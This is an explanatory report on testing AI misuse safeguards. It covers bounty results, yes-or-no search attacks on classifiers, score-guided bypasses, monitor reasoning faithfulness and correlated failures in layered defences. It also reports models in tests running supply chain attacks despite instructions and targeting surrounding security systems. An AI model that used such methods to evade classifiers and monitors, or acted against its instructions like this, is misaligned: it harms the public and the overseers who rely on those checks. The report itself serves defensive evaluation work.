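Anthropic acknowledges two ways its test was easier than a real attack. First, an automated grader quickly judged whether an answer was detailed enough by comparing it with the output of a model without safeguards. This was a form of privileged access, because a real attacker would have to try the instructions out, which is much slower. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who kept setting them off and fix the weakness. The test was harder in one respect, since real attackers have more than seven days.

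The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Most of the affected participants resubmitted, so the errors did little harm. In a small test that allowed no retries, an error like this could cause testers to miss the only successful attempt.

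### What later bounties found

Anthropic's later bounties admitted people by invitation or application. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers the company had not yet deployed. Under the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the reward is up to $35,000, and participants get free use of a copy that reflects the live model and classifiers.

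Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, report results for successive versions of the classifiers. They record a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack is listed as universal in the table below only if it got answers to all eight.

| Classifiers tested | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
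|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheaper two-stage version of the combined classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Testers found about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query in the second system as in the first. The counts are small, though. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find in the second system, at 100 hours compared with an average of 27 for the first, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single case. Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the reward structure for the third system, so its figures are harder to compare.

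The third system also shows how a bounty can mislead. Its participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but expert testers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore depended on the participants as well as on the strength of the classifiers. Testers later spent more than 1,700 hours on a newer version without finding a universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, but other testers might still find one, as they did with the third system.

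OpenAI's announcements of several bounties don't include results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that answered five questions in one product, the desktop version of its coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because nobody had won the lower sum or because it wanted more applicants. The GPT-5 bounty put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic requires participants to get permission before disclosing weaknesses, even repaired ones.

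Developers have good reasons to keep working bypasses secret, but those reasons don't apply to the number of participants, attempts and successes. Anyone who wants to rely on a bounty as evidence should ask the developer for these figures.

### Searching with yes-or-no feedback

In February 2026, Davies and other AISI researchers reported that an automated search had defeated two classifier systems when its only feedback was whether each query was flagged. Using accounts exempt from bans, the search took about 660,000 queries to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 to defeat the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

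Limited feedback therefore makes a search harder but still possible. A single verdict carries very little information, but software can collect a great many of them, so a developer shouldn't rely only on hiding scores to protect a classifier. Davies and colleagues still needed months to develop their search, and they expect that repeated flags on standard accounts would lead to bans. They recommend that developers monitor patterns across many interactions as well as judging each one separately.

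A team that types a few thousand requests by hand would probably miss a weakness that takes hundreds of thousands of queries to find. All the participants in Anthropic's public test together produced fewer than half as many interactions as either search used. The agreement should therefore state how many queries the tester may send and whether the tester may automate them. Automation alone does not make a negative result reliable. Davies and colleagues warn that weak automated attacks can give defenders false confidence.

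### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Test reports often give a number of attempts and say that none succeeded. Such a result puts an upper bound on the success rate. For example, suppose a tester makes 300 attempts on a product and all of them fail. If each attempt independently had the same probability *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. At any higher rate, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one success, so the 95% upper bound is about 1% per attempt. When a large number of attempts all fail, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

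A 1% success rate would still be a serious weakness, because an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a success.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 ideas, each tried in ten wordings, and all the wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together. The tester would then have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would rise to nearly 10% per idea.

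Above all, the bound applies only to the kind of attack tried. If all 300 attempts were single messages, it does not cover attacks that unfold over a long conversation, which might work every time. Testing more single messages would lower the bound only for single messages.

Testers also learn as they go, so the success rate doesn't stay constant. In Anthropic's public test, no participant cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four had done so within the next two. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a very large number of interactions with no complete success, and the formula would have given a tiny upper bound on the success rate.

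### Realism and wasted effort

The main advantage of public-interface access is realism, at least when the tester has an ordinary account. It also reveals no internal details, so a developer can offer it to hundreds of people with different languages, skills and ideas about how to attack. Anthropic says that public bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can uncover complex weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to find.

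The main danger of testing through the public interface is false reassurance. A developer can truthfully announce that hundreds of people failed to break a product, even if most of them spent only an afternoon on it and tried similar things. To judge such a claim, readers need to know how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts they made, what kinds of attack they tried and what account conditions they worked under.

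Testers may also spend their time attacking the wrong layer. In another invented case, an output classifier is blocking the answers to a tester's questions, but she thinks an input classifier is blocking the questions, because both blocks look the same to her. She spends a week disguising questions that already get through, then credits the wrong classifier in her report. OpenAI writes that testers of GPT-5.6 who could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels probed likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would have allowed.

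A developer can recover some of this information and keep the test realistic by logging which layer stopped each attempt, and with what score, and giving the tester the log once the attacks are over. The tester in the example could then correct her report before anyone acted on it. She could also pick out the near misses for a second round. The first round would still count as a test by someone who saw only what a customer sees.

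## Adding classifier scores and the monitor's reasoning

Testers who can see classifier scores while they work can respond to each one instead of waiting for a log at the end of the round. If they can also read a monitor's reasoning, they may learn why an attempt got through, provided the stated reasoning reflects what produced the verdict.

### How a score becomes a block

A customer can see whether the classifier blocked an answer, but not the score it gave. If the threshold is 0.80, harmful answers scoring 0.79 and 0.02 both reach the customer. The developer could block the first by lowering the threshold slightly, but a score of 0.02 means the classifier missed the harm altogether.

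One way to choose a threshold is to decide what share of harmless conversations the system may block. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A threshold of 0.80 set this way does not mean an 80% probability of harm. The same number may be strict for one classifier and lenient for another, so a tester who receives scores also needs the thresholds.

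A deployed system may also produce several scores for one conversation. In Anthropic's system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe (a classifier that takes the model's internal states as input and uses very little compute) scores the answer as the model generates it. The system smooths these scores over neighbouring tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so that one odd token doesn't trigger a block. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the conversation. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the larger classifier's (45%).

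A weighted average can hide disagreement between the probe and the larger classifier. Suppose the probe gives a conversation 4 and the larger classifier gives it −2, on a scale where higher numbers are more suspicious. The final score is 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.3. A conversation that both scored at 1.3 would get the same final score. A tester who sees only that score can't tell that only the probe caught the harm in the first conversation. The agreement should specify which scores the tester will see.

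### How many trials it takes to see a change

In another invented example, a classifier flags 97% of a tester's prohibited requests, and a change in wording lowers the rate to 90%. The proportion getting through has more than tripled, from 3% to 10%. If the tester sees only blocks, she needs about 190 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation is

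n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.97 − 0.90)² ≈ 190,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

She can do better by sending each request in both wordings and comparing the results. Even if the new wording never turned a pass into a block, she would still need about 110 pairs, because both wordings would give the same result in 93 of every 100 pairs.

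With scores, every pair can show a difference. If she tested six pairs and the new wording lowered the score in all of them, she would already have reasonable evidence of an effect, because chance alone would move all six in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 in 64).

This saving depends on a consistent shift. If the new wording raises some scores and lowers others, she will need many more pairs to find the average effect. Even a consistent shift may not help an attacker, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 changes nothing if the threshold is 0.80. Because experiments with scores can need so few pairs, testers can easily try twenty changes in an afternoon, and about one will look effective at the 5% level by luck. They should retest any promising change on fresh requests.

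Some classifiers also produce scores that are little more informative than a block. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared small open guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, a guard that gives only a label caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while one that writes out its reasoning caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which bunch near 0 and 1 and therefore rank cases poorly. The result depends partly on how Na extracted a score from that guard, but it still gives developers a reason to check how a classifier's scores are distributed before offering them to testers.

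### The weaknesses that scores help to find

The most obvious use of scores is to pick out near misses, which tell the tester which blocked ideas to pursue.

Records that show only success or failure lose this information. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated tools for attacking systems with permission, reports that most such tools silently record an attack as failed when they can't grade the reply, including when the provider blocked the reply or cut it short. The review argues that blocked and shortened replies come disproportionately from attacks that were working, though it presents this as an expectation, not a measurement. An end-to-end report should still count a block as a failure, because the attacker got nothing. Someone looking for weak layers should record blocks separately from refusals, with their classifier scores.

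Scores can also reveal a gradual decline over a long exchange. Suppose a prohibited question scores 0.95 at the start of a conversation, 0.93 after ten messages, 0.88 after twenty and 0.83 after thirty. With a threshold of 0.80, the system blocks it every time, and a tester who sees only blocks would probably report that conversation length makes no difference. A tester who sees the scores can estimate that the question will get through after about forty messages, and then check. Ready-made test sets may not cover such cases. For example, when Anthropic compared its probe with other classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, it cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens.

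A classifier may also score a whole category of prohibited requests too low. To find out, the tester can group plainly worded requests by subject and compare their average scores. If most subjects average 0.97 and one averages 0.84, the system may still block nearly all the requests, but a slight disguise could get requests on the lower-scoring subject through. The usual remedy would be more training examples on that subject. OpenAI reports that some of AISI's findings led it to do focused training of its classifiers, but it does not say whether any of them concerned a neglected category.

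A missing score can be useful evidence. If an answer gets through and the log contains no score for it, the classifier probably never ran. Anthropic learned during development and testing that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, and AISI found configuration faults at OpenAI that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Without access to scores, a tester could mistake such a fault for a prompt that fooled the classifier, and spend days refining wording that had nothing to do with the result.

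### Where to put the threshold

The scores of successful bypasses help the developer decide whether to lower the classifier's blocking threshold. Suppose a tester finds five bypasses that score 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.06 against a threshold of 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 would block the first four. No practical threshold would block the one at 0.06, so the developer would have to retrain the classifier or rely on another safeguard.

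The tester can't judge how much this change would affect harmless use, because that depends on how many harmless conversations score between 0.70 and 0.80. If they make up 0.1% of traffic and the product handles ten million conversations a day, the lower threshold would block another 10,000 harmless conversations daily. The developer can count them from its traffic. The tester should then attack the new threshold, since someone who got a request's score down to 0.74 may be able to get it to 0.69.

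Small differences in these rates matter at such volumes. Anthropic reports that its newer system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, compared with 0.38% reported for the original version of its classifiers. For ten million queries, that is 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. Some of those flags will have been correct, so the false-alarm rate is somewhat lower than the flag rate.

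An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers, even though all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A threshold that seems to cause few false alarms across all users may therefore cause many for biologists. Testers can help detect this by submitting harmless specialist questions along with their attacks and reporting the scores for both.

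Lowering the first classifier's threshold does less harm in a two-stage system, because flagged conversations go to the second classifier instead of being refused outright. For an earlier two-stage version, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its internal attack examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If a tester reports that the first stage is missing something, lowering its threshold may be an easy fix, though it requires more computing.

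### What the monitor's reasoning adds

A low score on a harmful answer shows that a monitor missed it badly, but not why. Two harmful answers could both score 0.10 for different reasons. Suppose a monitor's rules permit historical accounts of a weapons programme but prohibit instructions. The monitor passes an answer containing instructions, and its reasoning states that the rules allow anything about a historical programme. The monitor has misread the rule, and the developer can try rewording it. For the second answer, the reasoning discusses only the user's last message and leaves out an earlier one that made the purpose clear. The developer might then check how much of the conversation the monitor receives.

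The reasoning may also be correct while the verdict is wrong. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such errors. In under-enforcement, a guard model identifies a harmful risk in its reasoning but labels the text safe. In over-enforcement, its reasoning supports a permitted use but it labels the text unsafe. The paper reports both errors in a guard model trained to reason before it decides. A tester who saw only the verdict might conclude that a disguise had hidden the harm from the monitor, even though the monitor's reasoning had identified it. The developer might then rewrite rules that were already clear.

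Wang and colleagues checked whether the reasoning in each record applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from that reasoning. They used other models to grade the answers and acknowledge that more human checking would strengthen the evaluation. A tester with a few dozen puzzling passes can make the same checks by hand.

### Whether the text reflects the verdict

Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what drove the model's answer. Experiments give good reason to doubt that it always does. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which hints in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, strongly influenced models but rarely appeared in their reasoning. In other experiments, models appeared to settle on an answer and write a justification afterwards. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis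 Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), developers of guards that reason generally publish no analysis of whether the explanations are faithful.

Na tested a guard model for this problem by having it regenerate its reasoning several times for the same input. The majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A probe of the model's internal states gave the harmful verdict a confidence of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard's verdict was effectively settled before it wrote anything.

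That conclusion may be too strong. A guard whose reasoning was sound would also reach the same verdict each time, so the 5% figure isn't conclusive without the probe evidence. Na's study is a single-author preprint on small models doing short labelling tasks, and Na expects reasoning to matter more when a policy has several steps. Large developers' monitors may well apply such policies.

Answers can also depart from the reasoning that precedes them. *BEAVER* (2025) measured this in two reasoning models, with 50 samples of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task. On a toxicity task, when a model decided in its reasoning to refuse, the method still certified the answer as risky in 3.0% of cases for one model and 5.8% for the other. On a secure coding task, the models often drafted safe code in their reasoning, but the method certified the answer as risky in 22% and 49% of those cases. The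 models were doing these tasks themselves, not acting as monitors. A monitor's verdict resembles a refusal more than a piece of code, so the toxicity figures may be the better guide to monitors.

Automated checks of explanations also have weaknesses. *RealGuard* (2026) gives another model the original conversation and an explanation, then has it predict the safety label. An explanation that leads to the wrong label probably doesn't support the verdict, but the model may get the label right mostly from the conversation. The test also can't establish that the verdict was correct, and *RealGuard* includes an example of an explanation that supports a wrong label.

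Models that grade other models' reasoning can be far too lenient. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a jury of language models assessed analyses of security flaws in code. Although the jury was given the correct answers, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The paper concludes that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, so a wrong verdict is not evidence that the monitor's reasoning misrepresents how it reached the verdict.

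Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by treating the monitor's explanation as a hypothesis to test. If a monitor writes that it passed an answer because the conversation was about history, the tester can remove the historical setting and try again several times. If the monitor now blocks the answer, the setting probably mattered. If the monitor still passes it, something else was the cause, and the tester has used only a few queries to rule out the explanation.

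### What the developers claim, and the missing comparison

Anthropic writes that direct access to classifier scores let government testers at CAISI and AISI refine their attack strategies and do more targeted exploratory research. It adds that these testers built automated systems that improve attacks step by step, but does not mention whether those systems used the scores. OpenAI writes that access to the monitors' chain of thought, details of the safeguard design and the suspension of account bans made AISI's testing more efficient.

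Both claims are plausible, but they are the developers' own judgements, and neither company gives a figure for the time saved or the extra weaknesses found. The testers received several other privileges at the same time, so even a large improvement could not be credited to scores or reasoning alone. Charnock and colleagues likewise write that access to classifiers allows more targeted tests of safeguards, but cite only OpenAI and Anthropic.

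There appears to be no published comparison of the same testers with and without this feedback, although a limited search could have missed one. A developer could run such a comparison fairly cheaply by assigning testers at random to see scores or only blocks, giving both groups the same hours, and counting the distinct bypasses each group finds and can reproduce from an ordinary account. A third group could see the monitor's reasoning as well. Until someone does this, the best argument for sharing scores is the statistical one, which shows that a tester can learn more from each query but not how much more a skilled person would find in a month.

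### Weaknesses that no customer could find

The main objection to sharing scores is that testers may use them to find the wrong weaknesses. A tester can keep making whatever change lowers the score until she finds a combination no customer would have found. The developer then works on fixing that combination and gives less attention to the cruder methods that real users try. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that real attackers would lack the monitor's reasoning and AISI's other privileges, and that some failures AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to encounter. Such findings should therefore be given less weight when assessing the risk from real attackers.

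However, attackers who lack scores may still get that information. Logs of scores can leak, and an attacker can approximate the missing information with enough queries, as AISI's researchers showed with a search that used only flags. Once someone has found a bypass, a customer who could never have discovered it might copy it from a forum and use it without seeing a score.

The objection is strongest when the test is short, because following scores leaves less time for ordinary attacks. The parties can reserve part of the test, preferably the start, for work without scores, and mark each finding in the report with the feedback that led to it. They can also require the tester to repeat every score-guided bypass from an ordinary account, since a bypass that works there is a weakness in the product regardless of how the tester found it.

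## Switching safeguards on and off

A classifier score shows how one layer reacted to an attack, but not what the attacker would have got if that layer had failed, or whether another layer would have blocked the answer. To find out, the developer has to switch off different combinations of layers and let the tester repeat the attack each time.

### From an unprotected model to the whole product

The least protected configuration is a helpful-only model with no classifiers around it. Developers make one through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers have no safeguards to bypass, so they are testing the model's capabilities. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The experts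 scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Unprotected models need careful handling. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its tests only after making the changes it had promised following its July 2026 incident.

With refusal training alone, the tester attacks the ordinary model with its classifiers and monitors off, which shows how hard it is to talk the model out of refusing. The main jailbreak evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) works this way. Simulated attackers adapt to the model's replies and escalate over a conversation, and a grader scores each reply by whether it would meaningfully help someone cause harm. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that the evaluation measures only one layer because it leaves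 out the full production safeguards, and it calls the results directional rather than definitive.

Scores from such an evaluation depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In a similar evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model facing *n* attacks succeeds only if it resists all of them. A hypothetical model that resisted each attack with 99% probability, independently of the others, would resist all 100 attacks in a test only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Grading errors build up in the same way. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of safe replies as harmful, a model that never gave harmful help would still fail a test of 100 attacks 63% of the time. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both were tested with the same number of attacks and the same grader.

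To test one classifier alone, the developer usually has to put it around a helpful-only model, because if the ordinary model refuses, an output classifier has no harmful answer to judge. Running the classifier on a stored collection of harmful answers is cheaper. But stored answers are usually written plainly, whereas a bypass may change the form of the answer as well as the question, so the classifier may do better on the collection than against an attacker.

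Suspending only account enforcement lets testers continue past the point where a ban would have stopped them, so the flags they set off along the way are as important as the result. OpenAI reports AISI's view that, by the end of its 2025 tests of biological safeguards, getting past the whole moderation stack took sophisticated techniques. Developing those attacks also set off many flags, so AISI thought a malicious user would probably have been banned. AISI could reach that conclusion only because bans were off while flags were still being recorded.

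Only an end-to-end test, with every safeguard switched on, directly tests a claim about the product. It also covers the connections between safeguard layers, where AISI found configuration faults in OpenAI's products.

Running classifiers in "observation-only mode", where they score text without blocking it, is useful for more than supervising a test. OpenAI used this mode in one of its tests of whether Astra would cheat on very hard tasks. Testers of misuse safeguards can use it to get both the model's answer and every classifier's verdict on the same text in a single run. It is less reliable for long conversations, because a real user could not have continued the same conversation after a message that a classifier would have blocked.

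The order in which testers work through the configurations affects what they find. Anthropic gave government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, and writes that this let the testers develop attacks against the base models first and then refine them against increasingly strong defences. This is an efficient way to find as many weaknesses as possible, but a poor way to estimate how long an outsider would need to develop an attack, because an outsider faces all the layers from the first attempt.

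### Scoring answers against the unprotected model

To judge whether a bypass got real help from the model, the tester needs a full answer for comparison. A helpful-only model can supply one, and Anthropic writes that these models let government testers score harmful outputs precisely.

In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a helpful-only model a prohibited question. An expert lists 20 details that someone would need and finds 16 of them in the answer. The tester then tries two bypasses on the protected product and gets answers of similar length, one with 14 of the details and the other with three. Without the list, she might count both as successes. Without the helpful-only answer, she might call the 14 details a partial success, when the bypass extracted nearly as much as the model provides without safeguards.

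The tester should report how many details the bypass produced, as well as that number as a share of the helpful-only model's total. If the helpful-only model had produced only three of the 20 details, a bypass that produced the same three would score 100%, even though the attacker would have gained very little.

The baseline has some error because the helpful-only model was trained differently from the deployed one and may be somewhat better or worse at the subject. Its answers also vary from run to run, so a tester will get a fairer baseline if the expert builds the list from several answers rather than one.

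Bypassing safeguards can make a model's answers worse, and developers have sometimes hoped that this would limit the damage. The loss of capability that Cunningham and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4 was large enough to make this plausible, but the loss appears to shrink as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

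The loss also depends on the task. Across all the models, scores fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. This suggests that jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on long projects than on single questions.

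All four researchers work at Anthropic, and they recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks making an advanced model's answers worse when arguing that the model is safe. The evidence supports that advice for factual questions. It is less clear how well the percentages apply to real weapons work, because the researchers used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for it. They also reported only the best of ten ways of prompting the model for each jailbreak, so an attacker who doesn't know which way works best would probably see a larger drop in performance.

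OpenAI found that one jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol barely reduced the model's performance on long tasks. It took the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search and tested the model on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further mitigations.

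OpenAI needed both configurations to interpret this attack. The run with blocking off showed that the jailbreak left the model's abilities intact, so the safeguards caused the drop to 10.0%. The final figure of zero applies only to this attack. In every round of its testing before the release, AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards, often within hours, and it expected further testing to find similar ones.

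### Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks

Developers stack safeguards hoping one layer will catch what another misses. This helps less if the layers miss the same attacks.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a stack consists of an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier, and that each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets through all three is

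0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of the attacks that pass one layer also pass the next. Each layer still misses 10% when tested alone, but the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Out of 10,000 attacks, 10 would succeed in the independent case and 250 in the overlapping one.

A small end-to-end test may not show which case applies. If a tester tries 50 attacks on the full product, the chance that none succeeds is 95% when the true success rate is 0.1%, and 28% when it is 2.5%.

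A test of 500 attacks would probably distinguish the two rates, since it would produce about 12 successes in the overlapping case and most likely none or one in the independent case. But it wouldn't explain the result, because three independent layers that each missed just over 29% of attacks would also let through 2.5%. Someone who sees only the end-to-end rate can't tell whether the three layers are mediocre but fail on different attacks, or good but fail on the same ones.

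The best way to improve a stack of safeguards depends on whether its layers fail independently. If they do, halving the misses of any one layer halves the number of successful attacks. If the layers overlap, halving the output classifier's misses could achieve nothing, because the other layers might already stop every additional attack it catches. The developer would then do better to look at what the successful attacks have in common and add a safeguard that works on a different principle.

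The tester can tell the stacks apart by switching layers off. She collects 50 attacks that pass the input classifier, then sends them to the ordinary model with both classifiers off. About 25 will get an answer in the stack with overlapping misses, compared with about five in a stack whose layers are independent and miss 10% each. She can then run the attacks that got an answer past the output classifier in the same way.

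The overlap doesn't have to be extreme to matter. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for two layers that judge the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to simple multiplication. With two layers that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to raise the joint miss rate from 1% to 5%, which is the overlap in the example.

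In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges missed the same dangerous agent actions more often than chance would predict. Each judge missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions in a test set, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, that overlap would have been 1.1%.

OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by training GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of decorrelating them. It doesn't report whether the two miss different requests. It does publish its monitoring system's detection rates on prompts, on generated answers and overall, which allow a rough check of a related question. The table below converts them to miss rates.

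| Subject | Missed on the prompt | Missed on the answer | Expected to be missed on both if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In biology, the overall figure suggests that scanning the prompt caught about half the cases that scanning the answer missed. In cybersecurity, scanning the prompt seems to add almost nothing. This reading assumes that OpenAI used the same examples for all three rates and counted a case as detected overall if the system flagged it at either point, neither of which is in the card. Some overlap in the misses is unsurprising because the same monitoring system makes both checks. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, so the miss rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

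### What tests of single layers miss

Multiplying miss rates, even with a correction for overlap, assumes that each layer can block an attack by itself, but some layers can't. In GPT-5.6's monitoring system, a conversation reaches the reasoning monitor only if a faster classifier has flagged it first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier flags 90% of harmful conversations and the reasoning monitor would block 95% of them if it saw them all. A tester who examined the two separately and multiplied their miss rates would predict that 0.5% get through. The pair would actually stop only 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% and let through 14.5%, more than either would miss alone. OpenAI reports the performance of the combined system, which avoids this error.

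One layer can also change the input to another. A safeguard that rewrites the prompt or adds instructions changes the text the model answers, and therefore the answer an output classifier judges. Testing each layer in isolation does not measure this effect.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three experiments that people tend to confuse. A tester can attack each safeguard separately, with an attack designed for it, to see which prohibited requests it fails to stop. She can send the same attack to every safeguard to see whether they fail on the same inputs. She can also attack the assembled stack to see what an attacker would achieve. The formula for joint misses applies only when the safeguards have judged the same inputs. A tester can't use either of the first two experiments to predict how the assembled stack will perform.

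They ran all three on a stack of seven safeguards. Wherever the data were good enough for a comparison, the success rate they estimated from single safeguards was lower than the rate they measured against the whole stack. The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, when they had predicted 60% from the single safeguards.

They also found that the safeguards may not be the cause of the overlap. When they ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. A tester who finds that two layers miss the same requests should therefore run this check on the unprotected model before concluding that the layers share a flaw.

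A layer's measured strength also depended on the attack. One classifier cut the success rate from 74% to 3% under the main attack, but let through 19% under a different one that used a thirtieth of the search effort. The models were small and several years old, and commercial stacks may behave differently, so the exact percentages matter less than the warning that a classifier's miss rate is not fixed.

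Attackers can also target the stack as a whole. In *STACK*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that an attack designed for layered pipelines succeeded 71% of the time against an open-source pipeline that had stopped every earlier attack on a set of catastrophic requests.

### Results that lose their configuration

The most common mistake with these tests is to describe a bypass of one layer as a bypass of the whole product. If OpenAI had published only the 83.0% from its CyberGym test, readers could have concluded that anyone with the jailbreak could use GPT-5.6 Sol freely for cyber attacks, even though the safeguards at that stage were already stopping most attacks.

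As with score-guided bypasses, the tester should repeat each single-layer bypass on the full product and report both results. A bypass that fails there is still worth reporting, because it means the product depends on fewer layers to stop that kind of attack, and a later fault in one of them might let the attack through.

Figures from tests with safeguards off can also be mistaken for descriptions of the public system. The headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) doesn't mention that the attacks took place in a simulation with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. The article explains both, and adds that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such behaviour. Someone who saw only the headline, or the figure of 29.2% of runs, would misjudge what customers can do with the model. AISI was testing how the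 model behaves without those safeguards, and the figure was a sound answer to that question.

Developers can help by reporting which safeguards were active alongside each test result. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of certain simulated tests, and stated in the next sentence that the figures described behaviour without cyber safeguards, "not normal production use". But a journalist can quote the percentage and omit the next sentence, so stating the configuration in the same sentence as the result is safer.

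Published refusal rates can be misread in a similar way. Astra's refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, but jailbreaks are much harder to refuse than typical malicious requests, so it doesn't follow that 8.5% of all malicious requests get past even the model's own refusals. Comparisons between models can also mislead. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains that a fixed set of jailbreak prompts was designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were expected to score lower. To check that the improvement wasn't limited to familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

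A lower score on one layer doesn't necessarily mean a weaker product. In one of OpenAI's tests of the model alone, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. Over the same period, the share of harmless biology requests that the model answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, and OpenAI added the activation classifiers. A developer may reasonably accept a few more failures in the model's refusals if other layers catch them, but only a test of the full product can show whether they do.

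Here is an invented example of a result reported with its safeguard configuration: "With both classifiers and the monitor off, 12 of 40 attacks produced an answer at least half as detailed as the helpful-only model's. With every layer on and account bans suspended, one of those 12 still produced such an answer, after 31 flags." These two sentences show how well the model's refusals held up, how much the other layers added, and that account enforcement might have stopped the one attack that got through.

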